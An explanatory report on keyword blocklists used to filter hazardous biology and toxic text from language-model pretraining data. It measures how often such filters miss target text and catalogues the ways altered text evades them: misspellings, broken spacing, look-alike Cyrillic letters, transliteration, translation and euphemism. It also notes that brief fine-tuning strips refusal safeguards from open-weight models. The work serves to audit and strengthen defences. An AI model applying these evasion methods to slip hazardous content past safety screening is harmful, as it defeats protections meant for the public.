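# Keyword filtering of pretraining data and the obfuscated text it misses

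## How training text is filtered for hazardous and toxic content

Pretraining data filtering removes unwanted documents from the text on which a developer first trains a language model. Much of the unwanted text is merely low quality, such as spam, navigation menus and duplicate pages. Some is hazardous, such as technical detail that would help someone make a biological weapon, and some is toxic, such as abuse and hate speech. One way to find hazardous or toxic documents that takes little computation is to search for listed words. The search misses words that don't appear in their expected form because of typing errors, scanning faults, spaces between letters, a change of language or deliberate disguise, and the model may still learn from the documents that contain them.

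A language model is a program that predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. A token is a word or part of a word; "bread" might be one token and "sourdough" two. During pretraining, the developer feeds the model trillions of tokens and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. The model learns grammar, facts and manners of speech this way, without anyone choosing them individually. This text is called the pretraining corpus, and most of it usually comes from the web. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts that model's corpus at more than ten trillion tokens and lists Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, among the sources. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus whose web portion began as 245 billion raw pages. That is too much for people to read, so software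 has to filter it.

### Why developers remove text before training

The usual alternative is to leave the corpus unfiltered and teach the model to refuse harmful requests afterwards. Developers do this by fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on chosen examples, including harmful requests answered with polite refusals. The hazardous knowledge remains in the model, however. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier safeguards and reports that a few hundred steps of further fine-tuning, often fewer, consistently undid them. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and alter the weights, and developers can't recall them after release. If a model was never trained on the hazardous text, an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge rather than uncover it.

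The case for filtering also applies, though less strongly, to models that stay on the developer's own servers. Outsiders cannot retrain those models, but they can write prompts that get around a model's refusals, and O'Brien and colleagues doubt that screening prompts will ever stop every such attempt. But their filtered models could still use hazardous information placed in the prompt, as a search tool might do. Filters also discard harmless text. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites work arguing that safety training after pretraining tends to give better results than intervening earlier.

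Part of the disagreement may come from treating hazardous knowledge and toxicity as the same target. Hazardous knowledge consists of precise facts, which O'Brien and colleagues suppose a model learns from a small subset of its documents. Removing those documents would leave the model little from which to reconstruct the facts. Toxicity is a manner of speaking that requires no exact facts and appears in many kinds of text, including comment threads, novels and court reports. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that this difference could reconcile their results with those of other groups, who filtered toxic text and sometimes ended up with models that were easier to attack, even after safety training.

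If they are right, a filter's misses also matter more for hazardous content than for toxic content. One more insulting comment changes little in a corpus full of them, but a handful of missed pages might contain most of the hazardous facts the filter was meant to keep out.

### The pipeline, step by step

A web page typically passes through text extraction, language identification, quality rules, a keyword filter and a classifier filter, roughly in that order. Most of these steps are meant to improve the model's performance, not its safety.

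Extraction turns a page's code into plain text, but it can damage the content. Reflection AI wrote its own parser because common ones corrupted or dropped mathematics and program code. PDF files need optical character recognition, software that reads letters from an image of the page and can misread "corn" as "com". Reflection AI discards documents for which the software's average confidence falls below 0.8, but the remaining documents can still contain single misread words. Developers also remove duplicates early. Reflection AI went from 245 billion pages to 97 billion by dropping pages with identical text. An exact comparison misses copies that differ by one misspelled word, so a second pass looks for near-copies.

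Language identification then assigns each document to a language. Reflection AI used one program to divide ordinary web pages into English and non-English and ran the two groups through separate but similar filters. A recipe that switches between English and Spanish goes into one group, where the filters are built mainly for only one of its languages.

The next step applies quality rules, which are simple tests of properties such as a document's length or its average word length. Used carelessly, these rules delete good material. Reflection AI calculated that a standard set would have removed 80 to 88 percent of the tokens in its selected web pages on science, code and mathematics, so it filtered technical pages more leniently. Excluding non-English pages, the total still fell from 111 trillion tokens to 52.7 trillion after the removal of near-copies, to 19.5 trillion after the quality rules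 and to 9.7 trillion after filtering by classifiers that scored quality.

Quality filtering cannot replace a safety filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) tested two quality classifiers on web text in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, and most of the sentences that other tools had marked as toxic passed both. The stricter classifier removed 45 percent of all sentences but kept 69.3 percent of those marked as toxic. A well-written page can be hateful or dangerous, and a pipeline that keeps good technical writing will also keep the hazardous kind unless another step screens for it.

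The last two filtering steps are meant to remove hazardous and toxic text, called the target text in this report. A keyword filter, or blocklist, flags a document when it contains listed words or phrases, regardless of their meaning. A classifier filter is a smaller trained model that scores each document for hazard or toxicity and flags those above a threshold. Searching for words takes almost no compute per page. Running a classifier over a whole corpus takes far more, so some developers use the word list to select which documents to run it on.

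O'Brien and colleagues built such a chain for biology. They used a language model to compile a list of terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive topics, and any document containing two or more of the terms went to a classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled examples. The classifier stage used less than one percent of the computation needed to train the model itself. They could also skip the classifier and delete every document the list flagged, which was 8.42 percent of the documents in their pretraining corpus. The word list was the only check on the other 91.58 percent. In a chain of this design, the classifier can restore a harmless document that the list wrongly flagged, but it never receives the hazardous documents that the list missed.

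### Counting a filter's mistakes

Suppose a corpus holds 100,000 documents, of which 1,000 are target text, and a filter flags 2,000. The counts are invented.

| | Flagged and removed | Passed into training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target text | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Harmless text | 1,200 | 97,800 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of target text that the filter flags, here 800 of 1,000 documents, or 80 percent. The miss rate is the remaining 20 percent, and the 200 missed documents are the leakage. Precision is the share of flagged text that is target text, here 800 of 2,000 documents, or 40 percent. Precision is low even though the filter wrongly flagged only about 1.2 percent of the harmless documents. Target text is so rare that this small error rate still produces 1,200 false alarms, more than the total number of target documents.

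Precision is easier to measure than recall, since a developer can read a sample of what the filter removed. Measuring recall requires knowing what the filter missed, and a random sample of the 98,000 passed documents would contain about one target document in every 490. A developer can instead sample more heavily where errors are likely and then correct for the uneven sampling. Reflection AI did this for a detector of garbled, repetitive pages from its PDF reader and reports 92.0 percent recall and 89.5 percent precision. Its account of safety filtering contains no such figures.

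### What developers disclose

Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on English-language models and corpora. They chose models from six public leaderboards to include older and smaller systems as well as recent large ones, then followed references on filtering to find more papers. They checked each report for how its developers handled harmful text and grouped the approaches into eight strategies.

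| Strategy | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Takes text from trusted collections and applies no filter | BERT |
| Document seeding | Selects pages by a sign of approval, such as upvoted links on Reddit | GPT-3 |
| Quality-based | Drops pages that look too unlike Wikipedia, books or similar models of good text | Gopher |
| Toxicity classifier | Scores text for harm and drops what scores high | Dolma, the corpus for OLMo |
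| Rule-based | Searches for listed words or applies other fixed rules | C4, the corpus for T5 |
| URL blacklists | Drops everything from listed websites | RefinedWeb, the corpus for Falcon |
| Human-in-the-loop | Has people choose websites or label examples | ROOTS, the corpus for BLOOM |
| Safety policy | Applies the developer's own policy, described in general terms | Gemini |

Keyword filters belong to the rule-based group. Many developers combine strategies. Gemma, for example, is listed under both rules and classifiers. Another ten entries, including Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, are in a separate row because their reports mention no strategy. GPT-4 is also in that row, although Wang and colleagues report that both a word list and classifiers were used to filter erotic text from its training data. The two surveys therefore appear inconsistent about whether its developer disclosed a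 strategy.

Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey finds that developers became more open about filtering and then less so. Developers of early models such as BERT did not consider harmful text in the corpus. A second group published its methods and sometimes its data, so anyone could compare C4 before and after filtering. Most later reports come without the code or the results of filtering, and their descriptions have become generic. Gemma's developers, for instance, mention only "heuristics and model-based classifiers". Dolma and RefinedWeb are exceptions. Stranisci and Hardmeier interpret the trend as a loss of interest in filtering the corpus, with effort moving to safety training after pretraining. But developers could equally be filtering as much as before and reporting less about it. Wang and colleagues also found that most developers don't publish their filtering rules, and they call methods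 "blackbox" if they rely on an unpublished policy or an outside scoring service.

The newest models in the survey date from late 2024, and the 2026 documents mostly give no more detail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on filtering training data, which names only personal information as a target. OpenAI's summary for European regulators gives a little more detail. OpenAI writes that its measures to keep out content that is illegal under EU law "may include automated filtering, keyword-based rules, hash-matching, and model-based classifiers". (Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files.) By writing "may include", OpenAI does not commit to using any of these methods. Illegal content is also a different category from hazardous knowledge, much of which is legal to publish. The summary gives no word lists, thresholds or miss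 rates.

Other large developers are about as brief. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification", but does not specify what the classifiers look for. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* is more specific, stating that the company filters pornographic and violent material, and material that breaks laws on child sexual abuse, "on a case-by-case basis". For training data, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) refers to the preceding model's card.

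Reflection AI is far more open about its pipeline, but it spends several pages on how it judges quality and only one paragraph on safety filtering. The company removed sexual and similar "not safe for work" content and scrubbed sensitive personal information. It promises detection tailored to individual harms for future models. It describes no filter aimed at hazardous biology, and Beam scored 61 percent on a test of laboratory knowledge about human pathogens, the highest of 13 open models. The next four were within a percentage point, so the ranking means little, but the score does show how much of this knowledge the model has.

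Developers have a reason to withhold some details, since a list of hazardous terms can also guide readers to hazardous subjects. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but chose not to release their dataset of filtered text. This risk hardly applies to a recall figure, which would let outsiders judge a filter without showing them how to get around it.

New disclosure laws have revealed little about how developers filter training data. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, a review by the Irish research group AIAL, found no relevant measures in the section on illegal content that xAI filed for its Grok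 models. California has a similar law, AB 2013, and PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic as broad and general. The commentary *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* partly blames the law's wording, which requires developers to state when they began using each dataset, but not whether the data contained dangerous material or what they did to filter it.

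## How a keyword filter matches words and where it misses

A keyword filter compares the characters on a page with those in a list of keywords, usually after converting both to a common form. Many misses come from differences that remain after this conversion. Others occur because a page covers the subject in words that aren't on the list.

### The matching procedure

Suppose a developer wants to remove every page about food and lists the keywords "bread", "sourdough", "rice" and "turkey". The filter usually starts by converting all letters to lower case, so that "Bread" at the start of a sentence matches "bread". This causes a few false alarms, because Turkey the country now matches turkey the bird.

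The second step deals with characters that can be stored in more than one way. Unicode, the standard behind nearly all web pages, represents text as numbers called code points. *Stringalign* (Moe and Roald, 2026) gives the example of Å, which a page can contain either as one code point or as a plain A followed by a code point for the ring. The two look the same to readers, but a string search treats them as different. Unicode therefore defines several kinds of normalisation, which convert equivalent characters to a single form. NFC merges only sequences that should look identical, while NFKC also merges characters that share a meaning but differ in appearance, such as the ornamental letters people use on social media.

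Next, the software has to find where words begin and end. A common rule requires a space, a punctuation mark or the edge of the text on each side of the listed word. This keeps "rice" from matching "price", but it also keeps "bread" from matching "breadcrumbs". Chinese, Japanese and Thai text has no spaces between words, so under this rule a listed word in the middle of a sentence fails to match even when spelled correctly. Moe and Roald note that Unicode's word-boundary rules also work poorly for many Asian languages.

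The software then looks up the terms, counts the matches and compares the count with a threshold. Exact lookup is fast, and O'Brien and colleagues say the lookups in their biology filter run on ordinary processors and are easy to split among many machines. Raising the threshold flags fewer harmless pages that mention a listed word in passing, but it lets through more target text that contains few listed words.

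### Two real blocklists

The filter for C4, the web corpus behind Google's T5 model, removed a whole page if it contained a single word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words", according to *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). The list's compilers had originally wanted to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

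*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) later examined the documents that C4's word rule had removed, which numbered about 30 million out of 395 million. It sorted a sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31 percent of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The rule also removed 42 percent of the documents that a dialect model labelled African American English, compared with 6.2 percent of those labelled White-aligned English. The paper recommends against using blocklists to filter web corpora. Keyword matching was still among the most widely used pretraining filters in the 2025 survey by Wang and colleagues, who also warn that it can discard a large amount of data.

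O'Brien and colleagues built a more specialised list for *Deep Ignorance*. They used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to go through 15,231 papers on sensitive topics and extract technical terms that rarely occur outside science. (The paper's main text gives the number as 24,453, but that is the whole collection. The appendix gives the smaller number, which is the part set aside for building filters.) They then used the model to assess each term on its own and keep only those relevant to biological risk. They also counted how often each term occurred in the sensitive papers and in papers on general biology, and kept it only if at least 40 percent of its occurrences were in the sensitive ones. The final list had 6,178 terms.

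A random sample of 100 terms from the list includes "bioinformatics", which appears in many harmless texts. It also includes "coronaviruses", although the model had been told to leave out "coronavirus" because the pandemic had made the word common. Non-technical pages about Covid became a frequent false alarm. The terms also keep the spelling of their source papers, so the entry "in situ hybridisation" alone would not match an American paper that uses "hybridization". One medical term is misspelt, so the correct spelling would need a separate entry.

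The paper is inconsistent about how many listed terms a document must contain to be flagged. Most passages say two or more, but one sentence exempts every document that does not contain "more than two", and a diagram caption implies that one is enough. The authors' blog post also says two or more, and this section uses that threshold. Requiring a second term reduces false positives from broad entries such as "bioinformatics", because a job advertisement that mentions the word once still passes. On test papers, the list flagged about 98 percent of the target text.

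### Altered spelling, spacing and characters

A typing error can turn "bread" into "braed", and a scanner can turn it into "brcad". Fuzzy matching can catch both errors, which normalisation leaves unchanged because every letter is an ordinary one. A fuzzy matcher accepts any string within a set number of edits of a listed term. The usual measure is Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of inserted, deleted or replaced characters that turns one string into another. "Brcad" is one edit from "bread", but so are "broad", "breed", "dread" and "bead". "Braed" is two edits away, because swapping two letters counts as two replacements. A filter that tolerates two edits would catch it but also flag "beard".

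Fuzzy matching is safer for long words, since hardly any other English word is within one edit of "sourdough". It works badly for some technical vocabulary. "Vitamin B12" is one edit from "vitamin B2", and the list in *Deep Ignorance* contains many names of genes, cells and laboratory products made up of a few letters and digits. A developer could allow one edit in long words and none in short codes, but the software would still have to consider many near-variants of every term across some 410 million documents, and it would lose much of the speed of exact lookup.

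The search can also miss words with broken spacing. Some pages put spaces between the letters of a word for emphasis, as in "b r e a d", while others have a stray formatting tag or a hyphen left over from a line break inside a word. Words can also run together when a space or dash disappears. One page that O'Brien and colleagues reprint, a news item about lung transplants, contains "eosinophilshave" where a dash should separate the two words. The dash may have been lost in the corpus or in typesetting the paper. The filter still removed the page, which contains plenty of other technical vocabulary.

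Deleting all spaces before the search would repair "b r e a d", but it would also join separate words, so "her ice cream" would become "hericecream", which contains "rice". A narrower repair joins only runs of single letters. It is safer still to strip formatting tags and invisible characters, because they carry no meaning in plain text.

Characters that look alike are a harder case. *Data interference* (Di Cristofaro, 2025) studied their effect on language-analysis software, using the sentence "No matter what, love is love!" with two added emojis and the second "love" in ornamental letters. A person counts six words and two emojis, for a total of eight items. One program counted nine and two others counted thirteen. NFKC turns the ornamental letters back into "love". It also splits the single character "ﬁ", which some documents use in words like "fig", into an f and an i.

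However, NFKC destroys distinctions, for example by turning 2⁵ into 25. Moe and Roald consider NFC the better choice for most research because it preserves the text's appearance. A keyword filter can avoid this conflict by searching a normalised copy and keeping the original for training, so the only downside is an occasional false match.

NFKC does not merge letters from different alphabets. If the "a" in "bread" is the Cyrillic letter а, the word looks right to a reader but doesn't match the keyword. The Unicode Consortium publishes a table of such look-alikes, which covers about 6,565 characters according to paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. The table is meant for detecting suspicious text, not rewriting it. It conflicts with NFKC on 31 characters, so a filter that applies both can give different results depending on which it applies first.

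Rewriting every look-alike letter would also create false alarms in Russian text, where "сор" (litter) would become "cop". A filter could instead flag words that mix alphabets, which are rare in ordinary Russian and English but common in scientific English, as in "β-carotene". Some pages spell that word "beta-carotene", and neither NFKC nor the look-alike table makes the two spellings match. Several entries in the *Deep Ignorance* sample contain Greek letters, so a list of this kind needs both spellings.

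### Other alphabets, other languages and other words

People often write Russian, Greek or Arabic in Latin letters, which is called transliteration. The Russian word for bread, "хлеб", can be spelled "khleb" or "hleb". Character normalisation doesn't change either spelling, so the list has to include each common variant. People can also replace letters with digits and symbols, and Di Cristofaro cites research on people who do this to avoid censorship. Converting digits back to letters would recover "bread" from "br3ad", but it would also garble dates, quantities and the codes in technical names.

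Translation changes the whole word. A list with "bread" on it misses the Spanish "pan" and the French "pain". Adding both to a single list would flag English pages that mention a frying pan or back pain. Each language needs its own list, and the filter must apply the right one to each page. This is difficult when a page mixes languages (code-switching), because the filter may apply only one list to it.

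Multilingual lists have been in use since at least 2020, when *mT5* extended C4's method, including the removal of pages that contained bad words, to a corpus of 101 languages. *UniMax* (2023) updated the corpus and dropped from the lists any term that by itself removed more than 10 percent of the documents in a language. It also let through a random 0.1 percent of flagged documents so that models would have some exposure to every term and could learn to recognise toxic language. This exception makes sense for insults but not for hazardous instructions.

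Synonyms and euphemisms can evade a keyword filter even when the text is in the same language as the list. A page can discuss "loaves" and "the staff of life" without the word "bread". Normalisation and fuzzy matching don't catch these substitutes, and a longer list brings in words with other uses, such as "dough", which is also slang for money. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* notes that people can express hateful and lewd content without using any listed words, for example through innuendo. Exact technical facts are harder to convey this way because a reader has to know which substance or organism the writer means, though a plain-language description can still replace a specialist term.

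Some developers also filter pages by web address. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) identified adult pages with a list of about 3.7 million web addresses and domains. Such a list can catch a page whatever its language, wording or spelling, but only if someone has already listed the site. It works better for websites devoted to one kind of content than for a hazardous paper on a general scientific archive.

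### How many terms have to change

A single altered word seldom decides whether a document passes, because most technical documents contain many listed terms. Suppose a document contains n of them, and each has an independent probability p of being altered so that it no longer matches. With a threshold of two, the document passes if no more than one term remains intact. The probability that all n are altered is pⁿ. The probability that exactly one remains intact is n(1 − p)pⁿ⁻¹, because any of the n terms could be the intact one. The probability that the document passes is therefore:

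pⁿ + n(1 − p)pⁿ⁻¹

| Probability that each term is altered | 2 listed terms | 3 listed terms | 10 listed terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 0.03% | practically zero |
| 10% | 19% | 2.8% | about 1 in 100 million |
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 1.1% |
| 90% | 99% | 97% | 74% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A document with only one listed term always passes, even if the term is spelled correctly. One sentence in *Deep Ignorance* gives the threshold as "more than two" terms. With that threshold, a document with three terms at p = 10 percent would pass 27 percent of the time instead of 2.8 percent. The inconsistent wording hardly matters for a long document with ten terms, which would still pass only about once in 2.7 million cases.

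Text has to be rather poor for p to reach 10 percent. If a scanner misreads one character in a hundred, at random, it damages a nine-letter word such as "sourdough" about 9 percent of the time and a term of twenty characters about 18 percent of the time. Scattered errors at this rate will rarely hide a long technical document from the filter, but they are much more likely to hide a forum post or a short abstract with two or three listed terms.

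The formula assumes that errors are independent, but often they aren't. A writer who misspells a word tends to misspell it every time, and a fault in text extraction can remove the spaces from a whole page. People who deliberately disguise text target the words a list is likely to contain. In all these cases, the true chance of passing the filter is higher than the formula gives for the same average error rate.

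A change of language is the extreme case because it alters nearly every term at once. Some terms stay the same, including many abbreviations and product codes, and a Spanish article on baking may still call baker's yeast *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*. An English list can therefore flag some documents in other languages, particularly scientific papers in languages with a Latin alphabet. But if nine terms in ten change, a document with ten listed terms has about a 74 percent chance of passing the filter.

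### What earlier filters remove first

Much foreign and garbled text never reaches the blocklist because the language and quality filters described in the previous section usually run first. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) measured how much text several such filters keep from a random sample of about 670 million Common Crawl tokens. The first three rows of the table show single filters, and the last two show combinations.

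| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| English | Documents that a classifier scores as English | 28.2% |
| Repetition | Documents without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% |
| Stop words | Documents with at least two occurrences of words such as "the", "of" and "with" | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb rules | Documents that pass the three filters above and similar ones | 13% |
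| Full DCLM pipeline | What remains after removing duplicates and scoring quality as well | 2.1% |

These shares describe web text in general, so they don't measure how much obfuscated target text each filter removes, but how each filter works gives some indication. The English filter should remove most pages that are entirely in Spanish, including hazardous ones. A page with spaces between all its letters contains no intact "the" or "of", so it fails the stop-word rule. NVIDIA's *filters.heuristic_filter*, the documentation for part of a data-curation toolkit, describes a similar rule that also removes pages written in capitals, because it counts common English words only in lower case.

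An ordinary English page in which only the technical terms are altered would pass all of these rules. *Language ID in the Wild* (2020) describes a stricter method that comes closer to detecting it. The method removes a sentence if too few of its words appear in a list of known words for the language. The median list has about 15,000 words. This works well against sentences that are garbled throughout, but a list of that size omits most specialist terms, so misspelling them barely changes the count of known words.

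*Deep Ignorance* benefited from this earlier filtering. Its main training corpus was a version of DCLM, so most foreign text was already gone when O'Brien and colleagues applied their English word list. But half of the tokens in the final, smaller stage of training came from other collections, including one with many translation exercises. In a multilingual corpus the protection is weaker still, because the developer wants to keep the foreign text. *mT5* removed pages only when its language detector was less than 70 percent confident of the main language. *UniMax* raised this threshold to 95 percent to remove documents with little natural language, which probably removed more mixed-language pages too.

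Developers may also come to filter less for quality. Mohri and colleagues found that large enough models, given enough training, did better when trained on unfiltered Common Crawl than on any filtered version. They estimate that this could hold for a pool of 240 trillion tokens at around 10³⁰ computing operations, roughly 30 million times what O'Brien and colleagues used to train one model. If developers relax their quality filters as computing power grows, the blocklist will have to search more garbled and foreign text, which it does poorly.

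## How much target text keyword filters miss

O'Brien and colleagues' biology blocklist missed only about 2 percent of target text, but they measured this mainly on clean English prose. Web pages are more varied, and most studies of them have looked for toxic text in corpora that developers had already filtered.

### A recall test on biology papers

O'Brien and colleagues used a published collection of papers that experts had divided into sensitive topics and general biology. They set aside 2,444 of the sensitive papers as target text for the test. A language model then rewrote these papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles, because hazardous knowledge on the web doesn't always appear in scientific papers. For a second version of the test, they added web documents labelled by a larger model.

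| Source of test documents | Target text | Harmless text |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and other original texts | 2,444 | 7,483 |
| Rewrites by a language model | 7,338 | 5,401 |
| Web documents | 1,027 | 6,637 |
| Total | 10,809 | 19,521 |

The blocklist had 98.0 percent recall and 58.3 percent precision without the web documents, and 98.2 percent recall and 44.0 percent precision with them. The first pair of figures implies that the list missed about 194 of 9,782 target documents and wrongly flagged a little over half of the harmless ones. Many of the harmless documents were also about biology, which helps explain why the list flagged so many of them.

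Recall rose slightly only because of how O'Brien and colleagues chose the web documents. They wanted the classifier's training and test data to resemble the pretraining corpus, so they took pages from that corpus that the blocklist had already flagged. The list therefore caught all 1,027 hazardous web documents automatically, so the number of target documents grew while misses stayed at about 194. Precision fell because all 6,637 harmless web documents were false alarms. Hazardous web pages that the list missed could not enter the test, so the result doesn't measure recall on web pages.

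The papers were also a fairly easy test because they came from the same collection as the papers that supplied the list's terms, so they covered similar subjects in similar vocabulary. The rewrites add some variety, but a model rewriting a paper can take the technical terms from the original and normally spells them correctly. Someone describing the same procedure on a forum might use abbreviations, slang or misspellings.

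The 98.0 percent figure also combines papers and rewrites. Recall would be 92 percent on papers if all 194 misses were papers, and 97 percent on rewrites if all were rewrites. The list therefore worked well on both kinds of text, and O'Brien and colleagues reasonably conclude that it probably removes most documents of this type.

The test gives no estimate for other languages, because the labelled documents and the pretraining corpus are in English. The developers of a cybersecurity model searched chatbot training data for security topics with 795 English keywords. According to the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), the search missed relevant text in other languages and so underestimated how much there was. The developers then excluded non-English prompts from the analysis, which made the estimate more accurate for English but left the missed text in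 other languages uncounted.

Even a small amount of obfuscated text could account for many of a filter's misses. Suppose the list misses 2 percent of cleanly written target text and half of obfuscated target text, and that 2 percent of all target text is obfuscated. The overall miss rate is then:

0.98 × 2% + 0.02 × 50% ≈ 3%

Obfuscated text would make up a third of the misses despite being 2% of the target text. The two figures for obfuscated text are invented, and the biology test doesn't measure either of them.

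*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a blocklist for a different kind of target text, which portrays AI systems or similar beings in conflict with humans. Its authors labelled 529 documents, 230 of them as target text, then wrote a list meant to flag all 230 while removing less than 10 percent of the training data. The final list flagged 9.30 percent of the pretraining corpus. Because the list was designed using those 230 documents, perfect recall on them would not show how well it works on others. Many of the documents had also been found by searching web text for science-fiction terms, which made them easier for a word list to catch. If the finished list had flagged all of 230 new, randomly chosen target documents, the authors could have been 95 percent confident that its miss rate was below 1.3 percent.

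### Toxic text left in filtered web corpora

Toxic text is common enough that researchers can find it by sampling a finished corpus. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, a more recent web corpus. The labelling instructions distinguished toxic pages, which promote or enable harm, from pages that only discuss a harmful subject, such as news reports about violence. The table gives the share of pages labelled toxic.

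| Type of harm | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Ideological harm, such as health misinformation | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Sexual content | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Any of these | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |

Toxic sexual pages are about a quarter as common in C4 as in Common Crawl, while pages promoting hate and violence are no rarer. This fits C4's word list, whose five most frequent matches were all sexual or crude words when Stranisci and Hardmeier ran it on other Common Crawl pages. A second list, compiled from hate speech, mostly matched words about race and gender, along with the harmless phrase "married to". A word list can therefore have good recall for one kind of toxic text and poor recall for another.

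The FineWeb comparison is less informative about keyword filtering. Mendu and colleagues write that both C4 and FineWeb remove pages by keyword, but *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) describes FineWeb's filter as a blacklist of web addresses. If that is correct, the 3.9 percent is mainly evidence about address lists and quality rules. C4's other filters also affected its figures, so the word list may not explain all of the difference between C4 and Common Crawl.

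A miss rate also depends on how much target text the filter removed, so none of these percentages is a miss rate. Two audits of C4 allow a rough estimate for sexual content. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* identified largely sexual groups among the removed pages, totaling about 9.3 million pages. If 0.5 percent of the remaining 365 million pages contain toxic sexual content, the filter missed 1.8 million pages. The miss rate would then be 1.8 million out of 11.1 million, or 16 percent. The audits define sexual content differently, so the true figure could be quite far from this.

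Errors in the labels add more uncertainty. On 491 pages labelled by experts, GPT-4o found 79 percent of the toxic pages, and 87 percent of the pages it flagged were toxic. It found only 57 percent of the pages with ideological harm. Most of the 491 pages came from a pool selected with an earlier GPT-4o prompt, so the test may also lack pages that the model tends to miss.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give a formula for the effect of such errors. If θ is the true share of harmful content, r the labeller's recall and f the share of harmless items it wrongly flags, then:

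measured share = rθ + f(1 − θ)

GPT-4o flagged 2.1 percent of C4's pages as toxic. If it detected 79 percent of toxic pages and never flagged a harmless one, the true share would be 2.7 percent. If it detected the same proportion but wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless pages, the true share would be 1.4 percent, and nearly half of the pages it flagged would be harmless.

*What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021), an older audit, searched 5.8 million Common Crawl pages for hate speech with a word list and two trained classifiers. The list flagged 6.4 percent of pages at a threshold of three matches, and the classifiers flagged 4.0 and 5.2 percent. Although these totals are similar, each method found clear examples of hate speech that the others missed. The list's total also depended heavily on the threshold, falling from 17.8 percent of pages at one match to 1.2 percent at ten.

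Researchers could measure the recall of C4's list more directly, because the corpus is available both with and without the word filter. They could label a random sample of pages from the version without the word filter as toxic or not, then check what share of the toxic pages the list removes. If at least 2 percent of pages are toxic, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 200 or more toxic pages, enough to estimate a recall of around 80 percent to within six percentage points. The same method would need a far larger sample for hazardous biology, which is much rarer.

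### Looking for obfuscated text

Neither Mendu and colleagues, who studied only English, nor Luccioni and Viviano counted misspelled, code-switched or badly formatted pages separately. The nearest equivalent is a study of nonsense text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traced pages made by Nepenthes, a program that traps web crawlers in a maze of generated text, into FineWeb. It searched the more than 443 million FineWeb documents from two Common Crawl collections known to contain 36 of these pages, and found one. FineWeb's language filter had scored that page's text as English with a confidence of 0.985.

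One survivor out of 36 is about 3 percent, but with so few pages the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 14 percent. The result also doesn't show how a keyword filter handles misspellings, because the words on these pages are correctly spelled but make no sense together. A developer could use the same method, following known pages through a real pipeline, to measure how often misspelled or code-switched target text passes, without first having to find rare misses among millions of documents. To estimate an overall miss rate, the developer would also need to know how common each kind of text is.

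Another option is to search the whole corpus. In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) built an index of 1.5 terabytes of web text in French, German, Italian and Swiss German. Most searches take milliseconds, and the index supports both exact and fuzzy matching. A developer could search for a term on the filter's list both ways and examine the documents that only the fuzzy search finds. These would include misspellings the keyword filter missed, as well as unrelated words with similar spellings.

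Altemir Marinas and colleagues criticise earlier audits for relying on small samples, which can miss rare clusters of harmful pages. But a random sample can turn up a euphemism or foreign word that nobody expected, while a search finds only the terms someone thought to look up, or variants of them. Exact searches miss the variants too. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) proposes a safety report for each corpus that includes the number of harmful phrases per million tokens. This count would make corpora easier to compare, but it misses altered spellings for the same reason a keyword filter does.

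### Estimating misses from a random sample

Lawyers face a similar problem when they search large document collections for evidence, and they have developed ways to estimate what a search missed. They call the share of relevant documents among those left unreviewed the elusion, as *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) explains. For a training filter, the corresponding figure is the share of target text among the documents that passed. A developer can estimate it by labelling a random sample of them:

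estimated misses = documents that passed × (target documents in sample ÷ sample size)

A second sample, drawn from the documents the filter removed, gives an estimate of how many target documents it caught. The two estimates together give the filter's recall.

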